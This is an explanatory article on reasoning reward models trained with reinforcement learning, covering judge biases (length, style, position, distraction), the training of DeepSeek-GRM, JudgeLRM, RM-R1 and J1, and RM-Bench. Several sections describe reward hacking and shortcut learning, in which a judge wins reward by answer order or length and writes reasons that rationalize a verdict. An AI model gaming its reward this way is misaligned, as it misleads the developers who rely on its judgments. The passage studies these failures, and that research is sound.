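# Reasoning reward models trained with reinforcement learning: do their gains against length, position and distraction bias hold up?

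## Reward models, judges and the biases they are tested for

A reward model scores or compares a language model's answers so that developers can train the language model towards the better ones. Some tasks do not need a reward model because a short program can check a sum against the known result or run code against its tests. A program cannot check advice, essays or summaries this way, so a reward model grades them in place of a human reader. In each round of training, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model rates them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the language model more likely to produce answers like those with higher ratings.

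A language model trained on a reward model's ratings can pick up the errors in them. If the reward model favors long answers, the language model learns to write long answers, even when the extra text doesn't help. The problem can grow during training. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that a language model in training drifts away from the examples on which the reward model learned, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Developers also use the same kind of model as a judge outside training, for instance to rank finished systems on a benchmark, where bias distorts the ranking.

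### What goes in and what comes out

Suppose a user asks how many days February will have in 2100. A plain, correct answer reads: "28. The year 2100 divides by 100 but not by 400, so it is not a leap year." A more polished answer is longer and livelier but wrong: "Great question! **February 2100 will have 29 days.** Leap years come every four years, and 2100 divides evenly by 4 (2100 ÷ 4 = 525), so February gets its extra day!"

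A scalar reward model reads a question and one answer and outputs only a number. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) writes the probability that a reader prefers answer 1 to answer 2 as σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ is the logistic function, which maps any difference to a value between 0 and 1. If the model gives the plain answer 1.0 and the polished answer 2.0, its predicted probability that a reader prefers the polished one is σ(1), or about 73%. A developer can't tell from the score of 2.0 whether the arithmetic or the bold type produced it.

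A generative reward model is a language model that gives its judgment as text, with or without an explanation. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced DeepSeek-GRM, describes this text as a critique from which a rule extracts the scores. It also lists a semi-scalar type, which writes a critique and outputs a number alongside it. A scalar model normally returns the same number each time, while a generative model can judge the same answers repeatedly, with different wording and sometimes different scores, and the developer can add up the results.

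A reasoning reward model is a generative reward model trained to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict or score. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the name. Its prompt instructs the model to classify each question as reasoning or chat. For reasoning tasks, which include mathematics, code and anything else that takes several steps of inference, the model solves the problem before evaluating the answers. For chat, which includes open-ended and factual conversation, it writes a set of weighted criteria and judges the answers by those. If it treats the February question as a reasoning task, it should divide 2100 by 400, get 5.25 and conclude that 2100 is not a leap year before it evaluates the two answers.

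Judges also differ in how many answers they read at once. A pairwise judge reads two answers together and picks the better one. A pointwise judge scores each answer without seeing the other, and the higher score wins. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds on the same preference pairs. Some designs combine features of both. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model that reads both answers and then writes a separate score for each. Liu and colleagues call DeepSeek-GRM pointwise because it gives every answer its own score, but it reads all the answers in one prompt, and its developers shuffle them to avoid positional bias. A judge that reads the answers together can still be affected by their order, even if it scores them separately.

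| Model | What it reads at once | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical scalar reward model | One answer | One number |
| DeepSeek-GRM | One or more answers | Principles, a critique, and a score from 1 to 10 for each answer |
| JudgeLRM | Two answers | Reasoning, then a score from 1 to 10 for each |
| RM-R1 | Two answers | Reasoning, then the letter of the better answer |
| J1, main version | Two answers | Reasoning, then the better answer |
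| J1, pointwise version | One answer | Reasoning, then a score from 0 to 10 |

### How surface features change a verdict

A judge is biased when its verdict depends on something that has no bearing on which answer is better. The February pair alone is not enough to tell why a judge picks the polished answer. The judge may have responded to the answer's length or bold type, or it may not have learned the rule about century years. Testers therefore try to change one feature and keep everything else the same.

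Length bias means favouring an answer because it is longer (or shorter), with quality held equal. The bias is usually towards longer answers, which here favours the polished one. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, provides a cleaner test by comparing an answer with a wordier version that has the same meaning. For example, the plain answer could be compared with a copy that ends "In other words, the month will have 28 days, which is exactly four weeks." The copy deserves no extra credit, so a judge that regularly prefers it has a length bias, which many papers call verbosity bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the strength of this bias varies between model families, so a correction tuned on one provider's model may not work on another's.

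Style bias concerns presentation. The bold sentence, the exclamation marks and the compliment at the start all favour the polished answer but have no bearing on the calendar. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* measures such features by counting paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold type. Formatted answers tend to be long, and a test that changes length and style at once cannot separate their effects.

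Position bias means favouring an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. A judge with a strong preference for the first position picks whichever answer comes first, so swapping the two answers changes its verdict. This change is called a verdict flip. Position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders, reveals the bias. A judge that always picks the first answer scores about 50% on ordinary accuracy when the order is random, but 0% on position-consistent accuracy. A strictly pointwise judge cannot flip in this way, although *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a related effect in reward models when the text they score contains a list of options.

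Distraction bias means changing a verdict because of irrelevant material in an answer or in the prompt. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the sentence "Answer A will go hiking this weekend" is added to a comparison about where a pear is. The judge's reasoning focused on the hike, and it chose the wrong answer. If the same sentence came after the plain answer about February, a distractible judge may mark that answer down as confused and choose the one that says 29 days. Distractors also make an answer longer, so a long distractor tests for length bias too, and the two biases may push the verdict in opposite directions.

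### Why reasoning might help, and why it might not

Reasoning reward models rest on the hypothesis that a judge is less swayed by surface cues if it works through the content first. For example, once a judge has written down that February 2100 has 28 days, it has an explicit result to weigh against a reply's exclamation marks. In *RM-R1*, Chen and colleagues give an example in which an ordinary instruction-following model overlooks the emotional harm in an ill-considered reply, while the reasoning model considers the reply's effect on the person who asked. In *J1*, Whitehouse and colleagues observed the trained judges listing criteria, writing their own reference answers and checking the candidates against them.

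Results from judges with no special training give some support for this. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges asked to explain their decisions with the same judges told to output only the decision. Most were less consistent without the explanation. On the harder of the two test sets, consistency fell most for the weaker models, while a few of the strongest stayed as consistent or improved, so the benefit of explaining seems to depend on how capable the model is.

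Conversely, a judge might base its verdict on surface cues and then write reasoning to justify it. For example, it might favour a polished answer and then praise its "clear explanation of the four-year rule". Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call this rationalization bias. They test for it by holding the answers fixed, varying a cue that carries no evidence, and checking whether the ranking and the explanation stay the same. In one experiment, they padded one of two summaries with redundant text and measured how much probability moved to the padded summary. The shift was 4 to 11 percentage points when the judge gave a direct verdict with a short explanation, and 9 to 14 points when it first assessed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. It fell to between 0 and 2 points when the judge had to write notes with quotations, could not edit them afterwards,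 and had to score from the notes alone.

That result counts against the idea that any reasoning before the verdict protects against bias. It also suggests that for reasoning to protect, the verdict has to depend on what the judge wrote down. Tapwal and colleagues tested five small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using only prompts, and reported no confidence intervals, so their figures do not carry over directly to judges trained with reinforcement learning.

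For trained judges, the worry comes more specifically from the reward. The early models learned mainly from a verifiable reward, which a rule computes by comparing the judge's verdict with a known label. A correct verdict gets the same reward whether the judge reached it by calculation, such as dividing 2100 by 400, or by luck. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes an extreme case outside judging, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems in which option A is always correct. The reward is accurate on every problem but cannot distinguish a model that solves them from one that always picks A. Similarly, if the better answer is also the longer one in most of a judge's training pairs, the judge can get most of the reward by choosing the longer answer. Developers can remove the order shortcut by showing each pair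 in both orders, but there is no equivalent swap for length.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on verdicts alone and compared the judges' reasons with those of human experts. The share of the experts' reasons that the model recovered fell from 25% to 21% on general tasks and from 24% to 17% on creative writing. The share of the model's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from about 18% to 62%. The team thinks the model often picks the winner first. However, a language model labelled these flaws, and the verdict-only judge was the baseline for the team's own method. That judge also scored about 84% on RM-Bench, a test with deliberate style traps. Since a judge can reach good verdicts while giving poor reasons, reading its explanations will not show whether a bias is gone. Testing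 for bias requires changing superficial features of the answers, such as length, and checking whether the verdict changes.

### From prompted judges to trained ones

Using general-purpose models to grade other models became common in 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) recommended the practice because it is cheap to scale and the models can explain their judgments, but also described their position and verbosity biases. When GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 were tested on pairs of similar answers, all of them showed strong position bias, mostly towards the first answer. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) expanded the list to a dozen biases, including distraction. Meanwhile, developers moved from prompting judges to fine-tuning them on examples of good and bad judgments.

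Four reinforcement-learning papers followed within about two months. JudgeLRM (National University of Singapore) and DeepSeek-GRM (DeepSeek and Tsinghua University) appeared in April 2025, and RM-R1 (led from the University of Illinois) and J1 (Meta) in May. All four use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each sampled output with the average of its group. They address bias to different degrees. J1 has a reward aimed specifically at answer order, while JudgeLRM's prompt simply includes an instruction to avoid "order, length, style or other bias". Liu and colleagues describe DeepSeek-GRM as free of "severe biases", but their introduction specifies domain biases, not length or position biases.

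By late 2026, judges such as those of Wang and colleagues at Qwen and *R-Align* (2026) were trained on the quality of their reasons as well as on their verdicts. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) made removing bias the training goal. Other papers use judges that compare answers, with added safeguards. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) arranges 16 answers in a ring and has the judge compare neighbours, so that each answer appears once first and once second.

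### Who ran the test

Pan and colleagues warn that reported gains in this field are often hard to interpret and harder to reproduce, because the algorithm, data and sampling procedure all affect the result. They also treat conclusions from the many papers without peer review as preliminary. It also matters who runs the tests, because developers choose which prompt, benchmark and model version to report. Whitehouse and colleagues, for example, selected their J1 models by accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, and then reported RewardBench among their results. They disclose this, and the practice is common, but it slightly inflates their score on that benchmark.

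A developer test is a result from the model's own makers. A rival's baseline run comes from a team presenting a competing model. That team has little reason to find the prompt that best suits the older model, so a good score is more persuasive than a poor one. An independent test comes from a team with no competing model and deserves the most weight if the set-up is sound.

The grade depends on who ran the test, not on who published the number. *RM-R1* lists scores for DeepSeek-GRM, but these still count as developer tests because Chen and colleagues copied them from the original report, as the model's weights were not public. Copying scores also hides differences in how the tests were set up. The scalar model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 67.3% on RM-Bench in *RM-R1* and 70.5% in the Qwen paper, which took the figure from elsewhere. *J1* gives 88.6% for DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning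 model, while the Qwen paper gives 72.8% for a later release. These gaps are larger than many of the improvements developers announce.

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* is only partly independent, because it shares three authors with *JudgeLRM*. It counts as independent for DeepSeek-R1 and the other general models it tests, since those authors have no stake in them. It does not test JudgeLRM.

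## How the four models are trained to reason before judging

All four teams start with a language model that already follows instructions, and collect questions with two or more answers and a label for the best one. The model writes judgments of these answers, and reinforcement learning makes judgments with correct verdicts more likely. The teams differ in where they get the labels, how they prepare for reinforcement learning, and whether they reward anything besides the verdict. All results in this section come from the developers' own tests.

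| Model | Starting models | Data for reinforcement learning | Source of the labels | Reward for a judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | Gemma-2-27B; DeepSeek models of 16 to 671 billion parameters | 237,000 examples | Preference datasets | +1 or −1 |
| JudgeLRM | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 3 and 7 billion parameters | 100,000 examples | GPT-4 | Up to 4.2, for format, winner and scores |
| RM-R1 | Qwen2.5-Instruct and DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, 7 to 32 billion parameters | 64,000 to 72,000 pairs | Preference datasets | +1 or −1 |
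| J1 | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | 22,000 pairs | The way the team built each pair | 1 or 0 |

The figure for DeepSeek-GRM's data comes from Whitehouse and colleagues, who compare the sizes of the training sets in *J1*.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

For each pair, the model writes several judgments, with some randomness in the choice of words so that they differ. RM-R1 writes seven and J1 five. Each judgment gets a reward r, and GRPO converts the rewards into advantages. In *RM-R1*, Chen and colleagues give the formula for the advantage of judgment i:

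Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes the tokens of that judgment (words and parts of words) more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose RM-R1 judges the February pair seven times and picks the plain, correct answer five times. The rewards are +1 five times and −1 twice, so the mean is 3/7, or about 0.43, and the standard deviation is about 0.90. Each correct judgment gets an advantage of (1 − 0.43) ÷ 0.90, or about +0.63, and each wrong one gets (−1 − 0.43) ÷ 0.90, or about −1.58. The rarer outcome always gets the larger advantage in absolute value. If only one of the seven judgments had been correct, it would have had an advantage of +2.45, and each of the others would have had −0.41.

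Two further terms keep the model from changing too fast. GRPO gives no extra credit for moving a token's probability by more than a set fraction (20% in RM-R1) in one update. It also subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, here the model before reinforcement learning.

The reward is the same for a lucky verdict as for a calculated one, and GRPO applies it equally to every token of a judgment. All five correct judgments about February get +0.63, even if two of them chose the plain answer because it came first. Over many pairs, training favors calculation only if it produces correct verdicts more often than shortcuts like this one.

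GRPO can correct a bias only on pairs where the judge's sampled verdicts differ. When all seven verdicts are right, or all seven are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. A judge therefore learns nothing from the February pair if it prefers the polished answer all seven times, or if it picks the right answer all seven times because it prefers short answers.

### DeepSeek-GRM

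Liu and colleagues call their method Self-Principled Critique Tuning. Before its critique, the model writes principles, meaning criteria suited to the question at hand.

The team trained the model to write principles, instead of just asking it for them, because of a preliminary experiment. On the Chat Hard part of RewardBench, GPT-4o picked the better answer 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% of the time with principles it had written itself. When the team kept only the principles that had led GPT-4o to correct scores, accuracy rose to 77.8%. Google's smaller Gemma-2-27B gained more, from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and to 68.0% with the filtered ones. Good principles therefore help, but filtering them requires labels that show which answer is better, so a judge cannot use the filter on new questions.

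Training has two stages. In the first, rejective fine-tuning, a model judges each item several times. The team discards the wrong judgments, along with items that the model always gets right, and fine-tunes on what remains. For hard items that the model rarely judges correctly, the team can add the label to the prompt, which it calls hinted sampling. Liu and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques when given the hint, especially on reasoning tasks. This is close to the rationalization described in the previous section, since the model knows the verdict and writes an argument for it. Leaving the hinted judgments out of the fine-tuning data lowered the team's average over four benchmark scores by 0.8 points, while leaving out the unhinted ones lowered it by 1.4.

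The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. A judgment receives +1 if the best answer gets a strictly higher score than every other answer, and −1 otherwise, so a tie counts as an error. When the model judges only one answer, its score must match the label exactly. The team doesn't reward correct formatting, but uses a larger KL penalty to preserve the format and avoid "severe biases". This penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, which can stop a new bias from growing but doesn't correct one the starting model already has.

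Ablations that remove one component at a time suggest that each contributes a little. The full model averages 69.9, against 68.8 after fine-tuning alone and 67.5 without principles. Reinforcement learning adds more when the rejective fine-tuning data is left out, raising the average from 66.1 to 68.7.

In use, DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same answers many times and add up the scores. Suppose three samples give scores of 7, 8 and 6 to the plain answer about February, which is correct, and 8, 5 and 6 to the polished one. The first judgment is wrong and the third is a tie, but the plain answer wins by 21 to 19. The team shuffles the answers before each sample, so a preference for one position tends to cancel out. A preference for length does not, because the polished answer is longer in every order and so benefits in every sample.

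The team also trained a second model, the meta reward model, to predict whether a judgment is correct. It scores all the sampled judgments, and only the higher-scoring half count in the vote. The meta reward model is a scalar model, so it gives each written judgment a single number with no explanation.

The average rises to 71.0 with 32 samples and to 72.8 with the meta reward model. Liu and colleagues report gains of 3.1 and 4.9 points over a single random sample, which scores 67.9. The gains are 1.1 and 2.9 points over the model's default setting, which always picks the most probable next token. None of the benchmarks in this average isolates length or position bias. The team announced that it would release the models, but RM-R1's developers had no weights to test.

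### JudgeLRM

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen and colleagues train Qwen2.5-Instruct with reinforcement learning, without preparatory training. They make one pass through the training set of JudgeLM, an earlier judge. The labels are scores that GPT-4 gave to pairs of answers. The prompt asks for scores based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail.

The reward has four parts:

- Format: 1 if the reasoning and scores stand in the right tags, −0.5 if a score lies outside the range of 1 to 10, and −1 for severe errors.
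- Relation: 2 if the judge's scores favour the same answer as GPT-4's (or tie when GPT-4's do), and −1.5 otherwise.
- Absolute: 1 if both scores match GPT-4's exactly, or 0.6 if the winner is right and the two scores together are off by no more than 2 points.
- Confidence: 0.2 if the winner is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's.

Suppose GPT-4 gave the plain answer about February a 9 and the polished one a 3. Four possible judgments would earn these rewards:

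| Judge's scores (plain, polished) | Format | Relation | Absolute | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 8, 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 7, 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 4, 8 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

This reward carries more information than +1 or −1 because it also distinguishes between correct judgments. However, a wrong verdict receives the same penalty whether the judge missed by one point or by nine, so the reward can encourage larger score gaps when the judge is right but never discourages them when it is wrong.

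The larger concern is that the rule checks whether JudgeLRM agrees with GPT-4, not whether the verdict is correct. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* found position bias in GPT-4, among other judges. If GPT-4 gave a long answer too high a score, JudgeLRM is rewarded for doing the same and gets the full bonus for copying the exact number. JudgeLM's test set has the same weakness, since its labels also come from GPT-4. Results on PandaLM, a test of about 1,000 comparisons with human labels, deserve more weight.

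Chen and colleagues trained a version without the absolute and confidence rewards. On PandaLM, its F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 70.4, against 75.1 for the full model. When they left tied pairs out of the test, a version without the score rewards reached 82.4 and the full model 83.5, so the extra rewards may help mainly with recognising ties.

### RM-R1

In *RM-R1*, Chen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning alone does not bring out a model's full ability to reason about answers, particularly in chat, where a small model may never find good criteria by itself. They therefore first train the model to imitate reasoning written by stronger models, a step called distillation.

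The team collected about 72,000 preference pairs and set aside about 8,700 of them (12%) for this stage. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a judgment for each pair. About a quarter of these judgments were wrong, mostly on harder chat questions. For those, the team gave OpenAI's o3 the original prompt, the faulty judgment and the correct verdict, and had it write a corrected judgment. The model then learned to reproduce the reasoning and the verdict word by word.

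The corrected judgments have the same weakness as DeepSeek's hinted samples, because they were written with the verdict already known. They are concentrated in chat comparisons, where no calculation can settle which response is better. Some of the reasoning RM-R1 imitates may therefore be skilled justification of a given verdict. Chen and colleagues do not test for this.

The model is then trained with reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs, about 64,000, with a reward of +1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one. The team tried adding a reward for format and saw no significant difference. During this stage the model uses the prompt described in the previous section, which tells it to sort questions into chat and reasoning. For chat, the prompt also tells it to justify its criteria and to quote or summarise the answers as it applies them. A second set of RM-R1 models starts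 from DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models. Because those were already trained on 800,000 examples, this second set skips the distillation stage and uses all 72,000 pairs for reinforcement learning.

To measure what each step adds, the team trained several versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared their accuracy on RewardBench:

| Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
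|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| … with written criteria | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| … and sorting into chat or reasoning | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| … and distillation first (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points between the original model and RM-R1, the two prompt changes for 1.3, and distillation for 0.6. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the effect of reinforcement learning alone as slight and its claim that distillation brings gains "across all axes". The distilled version scores 1.1 points lower on reasoning tasks. Most of the gain from distillation comes from ordinary chat, where the score rises by 3 points, or about 11 of 358 pairs, and only returns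 to roughly the original model's level.

The team also fine-tuned the same starting model on the full data to output the verdict without reasoning. This version scored 90.9 on RewardBench, half a point below RM-R1. The difference was much larger on RMB, a broader test of helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 kinds of situation, where the scores were 65.9 and 73.0. The reasoning version also scores higher on RM-Bench, which the next section covers. A high score on RewardBench is therefore weak evidence that a judge benefits from reasoning.

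Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect of distillation with a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, using the 14-billion-parameter model. Answer A is a bare list of 11 symptoms. Answer B explains the disease, describes 7 symptoms in a sentence or two each and recommends seeing a doctor. The version without distillation judged the answers by relevance (40%), comprehensiveness (30%) and clarity (30%). It chose answer A, citing its wide range of symptoms. RM-R1 gave accuracy the greatest weight, at 40%. It identified some entries in answer A that are not typical of the disease, such as "painful red or yellow skin lesions", and chose answer B.

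The developers read this example as a contrast between surface features and content. The judge without distillation did credit answer A's longer list without checking its entries, and two of the 11, "fatigue and weakness" and "tiredness and weakness after physical activity", nearly repeat each other. But answer A is by far the shorter text, so a judge with the usual length bias would have chosen answer B, as RM-R1 did. The example shows RM-R1 checking items while the other judge counts them, but it cannot show that RM-R1 resists length bias. It is also a single case that the developers selected.

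Without distillation, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote longer and longer judgments during training until its reward dropped sharply near the end, which the team suspects was due to overfitting. With distillation, its judgments got shorter and then longer again, while its reward rose steadily.

### J1

Whitehouse and colleagues build each pair of answers so that one should be worse, which gives them labels without using human preferences or another model's scores. For 17,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, a language model slightly alters the user's request and answers the altered version. That answer serves as the worse answer to the original request. For 5,000 problems from the MATH dataset, the worse answer is a solution that reaches the wrong result.

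This method may help against style bias. The worse WildChat answer is a proper attempt at a slightly different request, so it should look about as polished as the better one, and a judge that relies on polish would gain little. However, the method does not control length, and it tends to produce one kind of flaw, an answer that misses what the user asked for.

The judge got a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. Its instructions were to write criteria, a detailed comparison and, where useful, a reference answer. Each pair appeared in both orders within the same training batch. To counter position bias, the team also trained a variant with a consistency reward and a pointwise variant. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained with a KL penalty and the 70-billion-parameter model without one, which left the larger model freer to explore.

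J1 allows an unusually clean comparison of training methods because an earlier Meta judge, EvalPlanner, learned from the same pairs through direct preference optimization. That method trains on fixed sets of better and worse judgments, while J1's reinforcement learning samples new ones throughout. On PPE, a large benchmark that combines human preferences with correctness tests, J1 scored 59.8 against EvalPlanner's 54.1 at the smaller model size and 69.6 against 67.9 at the larger. On RewardBench, J1 led by 2.7 points at the smaller size and trailed by 0.5 at the larger. Reinforcement learning seems to have helped the smaller model more.

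Another of the team's experiments gives a rough idea of how much such scores vary by chance. The team trained a version of the 8-billion-parameter J1 with a negative reward for wrong verdicts. Under the GRPO formula above, this should make no difference. Rewards of +1 and −1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Yet the new model scored 2.9 points higher on JudgeBench and 6.3 points lower on FollowBenchEval, a test of 205 pairs about following detailed instructions. If J1 uses the standard formula and treats an unreadable verdict like a wrong one, those differences are noise between training runs. A gain of a few points on tests of this size is therefore weak evidence without repeated runs.

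### Longer reasoning

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen and colleagues tested whether rewarding longer reasoning improves a judge. This concerns the length of the judge's own text, which is separate from length bias in the answers it reads. They added a bonus of 0.2 for reasoning longer than 120 tokens and a penalty of 1 for reaching the token limit. F1 on PandaLM fell from 75.1 to 71.3, and the team concluded that encouraging verbosity does not help.

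The details make the result less clear. Agreement with the human labels stayed at 78.28% and precision rose slightly, while recall fell from 75.7 to 69.2. Since overall agreement didn't change, the drop in recall probably means the judge did worse on a less common outcome, perhaps ties, which make up about a tenth of the test. The threshold of 120 tokens is also low, at roughly one paragraph, so the experiment tested a small intervention.

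RM-R1's developers instead varied the token limit. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, using the same limit in training and testing, and average accuracy improved as the limit rose. The two findings are compatible because a higher limit lets the judge write more when a question needs it, while a length bonus rewards extra text even when it adds nothing. J1's results are consistent with this. Its pairwise judges settled at around 500 tokens without any length reward, and when Whitehouse and colleagues added a bonus for more varied output, the judgments became longer and more repetitive and most scores fell.

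Liu and colleagues are more sceptical of long reasoning in general. On a sample of 300 RewardBench items, DeepSeek-R1, which writes very long chains of reasoning, did worse than a 236-billion-parameter judge trained with only the fine-tuning stage of their method. But DeepSeek-R1 had no training as a judge, so its lower score could be due to that rather than to the length of its reasoning.

### Measures against bias

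The simplest measure against bias is an instruction in the prompt. JudgeLRM's prompt warns against order, length and style bias, but it also counts "level of detail" in an answer's favour, which could help longer answers. J1's prompt says that neither the order nor the length of the answers should influence the verdict, and the prompts for RM-R1's comparison runs also warn against length bias. It is unclear how much these warnings help. Whitehouse and colleagues compared two prompts for J1, but both contain the warning, so the comparison can't show its effect. GRPO does not enforce the warning either, because every judgment in a group follows the same prompt and ignoring the warning lowers the reward only when it leads to a wrong verdict.

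The training pairs therefore matter more than the prompt. About 12% of RM-R1's data, or 8,504 pairs, comes from OffsetBias, a dataset for making judges less biased, which Chen and colleagues list under length bias. When the longer answer in a pair is worse, a judge that goes by length loses its reward, and GRPO can use that to correct the judge. RM-R1's comparison runs vary the prompt and the training stages but do not leave out the OffsetBias pairs, so the contribution of those pairs is unknown.

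The team also removed data that would have taught the judge a shortcut. In one part of the Skywork preference dataset, about 30% of it, every rejected answer contained a stray token that marks the start of a chat turn, and no accepted answer did. The rejected answers also tended to run over several turns, while the accepted ones had a single turn. A judge could have earned a perfect reward on these pairs by looking for the token. The team dropped this part, which was mostly mathematics and code, and used other sources for those subjects. One source has 8,000 code pairs, each made up of a working program and a copy with deliberate bugs. The two programs probably differ little in length or style, so the judge has to find the bugs.

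The stray token was easy to remove because it revealed the answer every time. A weaker pattern, such as better answers being longer in two pairs out of three, is harder to remove because deleting every pair that fits it would discard most of the data.

Chen and colleagues argue formally that reinforcement learning handles such patterns better than imitation. They compare a robust feature, such as correct arithmetic, with a trivial one, such as length. When the two point to different answers, a judge can learn that length is a poor guide. Imitation uses only examples filtered for quality, while reinforcement learning also includes failed attempts. If the features conflict more often in failed attempts, then a larger share of the cases in reinforcement learning contain a conflict. For instance, suppose 80% of attempts are good, and the features conflict in 5% of the good attempts and 25% of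 the bad ones. The features then conflict in 5% of the examples used for imitation and in 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25%, or 9%, of those used for reinforcement learning.

The arithmetic is sound, but the argument depends on the features disagreeing more often among failures, and the team supports this assumption only by calling it natural. The argument also requires pairs in which the longer answer is worse. If the longer answer were always better, both percentages would be zero and reinforcement learning would have no advantage. Even with such pairs, a judge that gets one wrong in all seven samples receives no signal from it.

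## RM-Bench: can the judge prefer a plain correct answer to a polished wrong one?

The February example pairs a short correct answer with a longer, livelier wrong one. RM-Bench contains thousands of such comparisons, and RM-R1's developers report their clearest lead over other reward models on it. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) designed *RM-Bench* to fix a weakness in earlier benchmarks, which often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. Those answers differ in style as well as quality, so a reward model can score well by recognising the stronger model's style. RM-Bench takes nearly all its answers from one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and varies the style separately.

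### How the pairs are made

The benchmark covers four domains. The last two columns give the average length, in tokens, of the shortest correct answers and the longest wrong ones.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes the wrong answer wrong | Concise correct answer | Formatted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | An inserted factual error | 40 | 489 |
| Mathematics | 529 | A wrong result | 319 | 720 |
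| Code | 228 | A program that fails its tests | 503 | 658 |
| Safety | 441 | Help with a harmful request, or refusal of a harmless one | 25 | 438 |

The chat prompts come from AlpacaEval, an older test of open-ended conversation. The team removed 286 prompts that do not depend on facts about the world, and GPT-4o answered the remaining 519. To get the wrong versions, the team showed GPT-4o a series of sentences with errors inserted, such as one that gives the human knee a third cruciate ligament, and had it insert similar errors into its own answers. Human annotators dropped a prompt if the original answer contained a mistake or the altered one did not.

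For mathematics and code, GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and the team used known results or unit tests to pick one correct and one incorrect answer. In one code problem, a function has to round 14.5 to 15. The correct program handles halfway cases itself. The wrong one uses Python's built-in rounding function and includes a false note that it rounds halves away from zero. Both programs look competent, so a judge has to know how Python rounds or work through the example.

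Of the safety prompts, 284 are harmful requests that the model should refuse. The other 157 only sound harmful, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and a refusal is the wrong answer.

GPT-4o's original answers are long and use Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold type. The team had GPT-4o strip the markup to make a detailed plain version, then summarise that version to make a concise one. Every prompt therefore has three correct and three wrong answers. Style can mislead a judge much more in some domains than in others. In chat, the formatted wrong answer is about 12 times as long as the concise correct one, compared with only 1.3 times in code.

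RM-Bench tests only these two style features. Liu, Yao and colleagues found one reward model that preferred bare code to code with an explanation, a bias the benchmark does not cover. They also warn that a judge built on GPT-4o might favour GPT-4o's style.

### Easy, normal and hard accuracy

Pairing each of the three correct answers with each of the three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per prompt, or 11,943 in all. A scalar model scores just the six answers, while a pairwise judge must evaluate all nine pairs.

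Suppose a scalar model judges the February question. It gives 1.0 for the correct number of days, 0.8 for a detailed answer and 1.5 for a detailed answer with Markdown. The scores are in brackets below, and a tick means the correct answer scores higher.

| | Wrong, concise (0.0) | Wrong, detailed (0.8) | Wrong, formatted (1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise (1.0)** | ✓ normal | ✓ hard | ✗ hard |
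| **Correct, detailed (1.8)** | ✓ easy | ✓ normal | ✓ hard |
| **Correct, formatted (2.5)** | ✓ easy | ✓ easy | ✓ normal |

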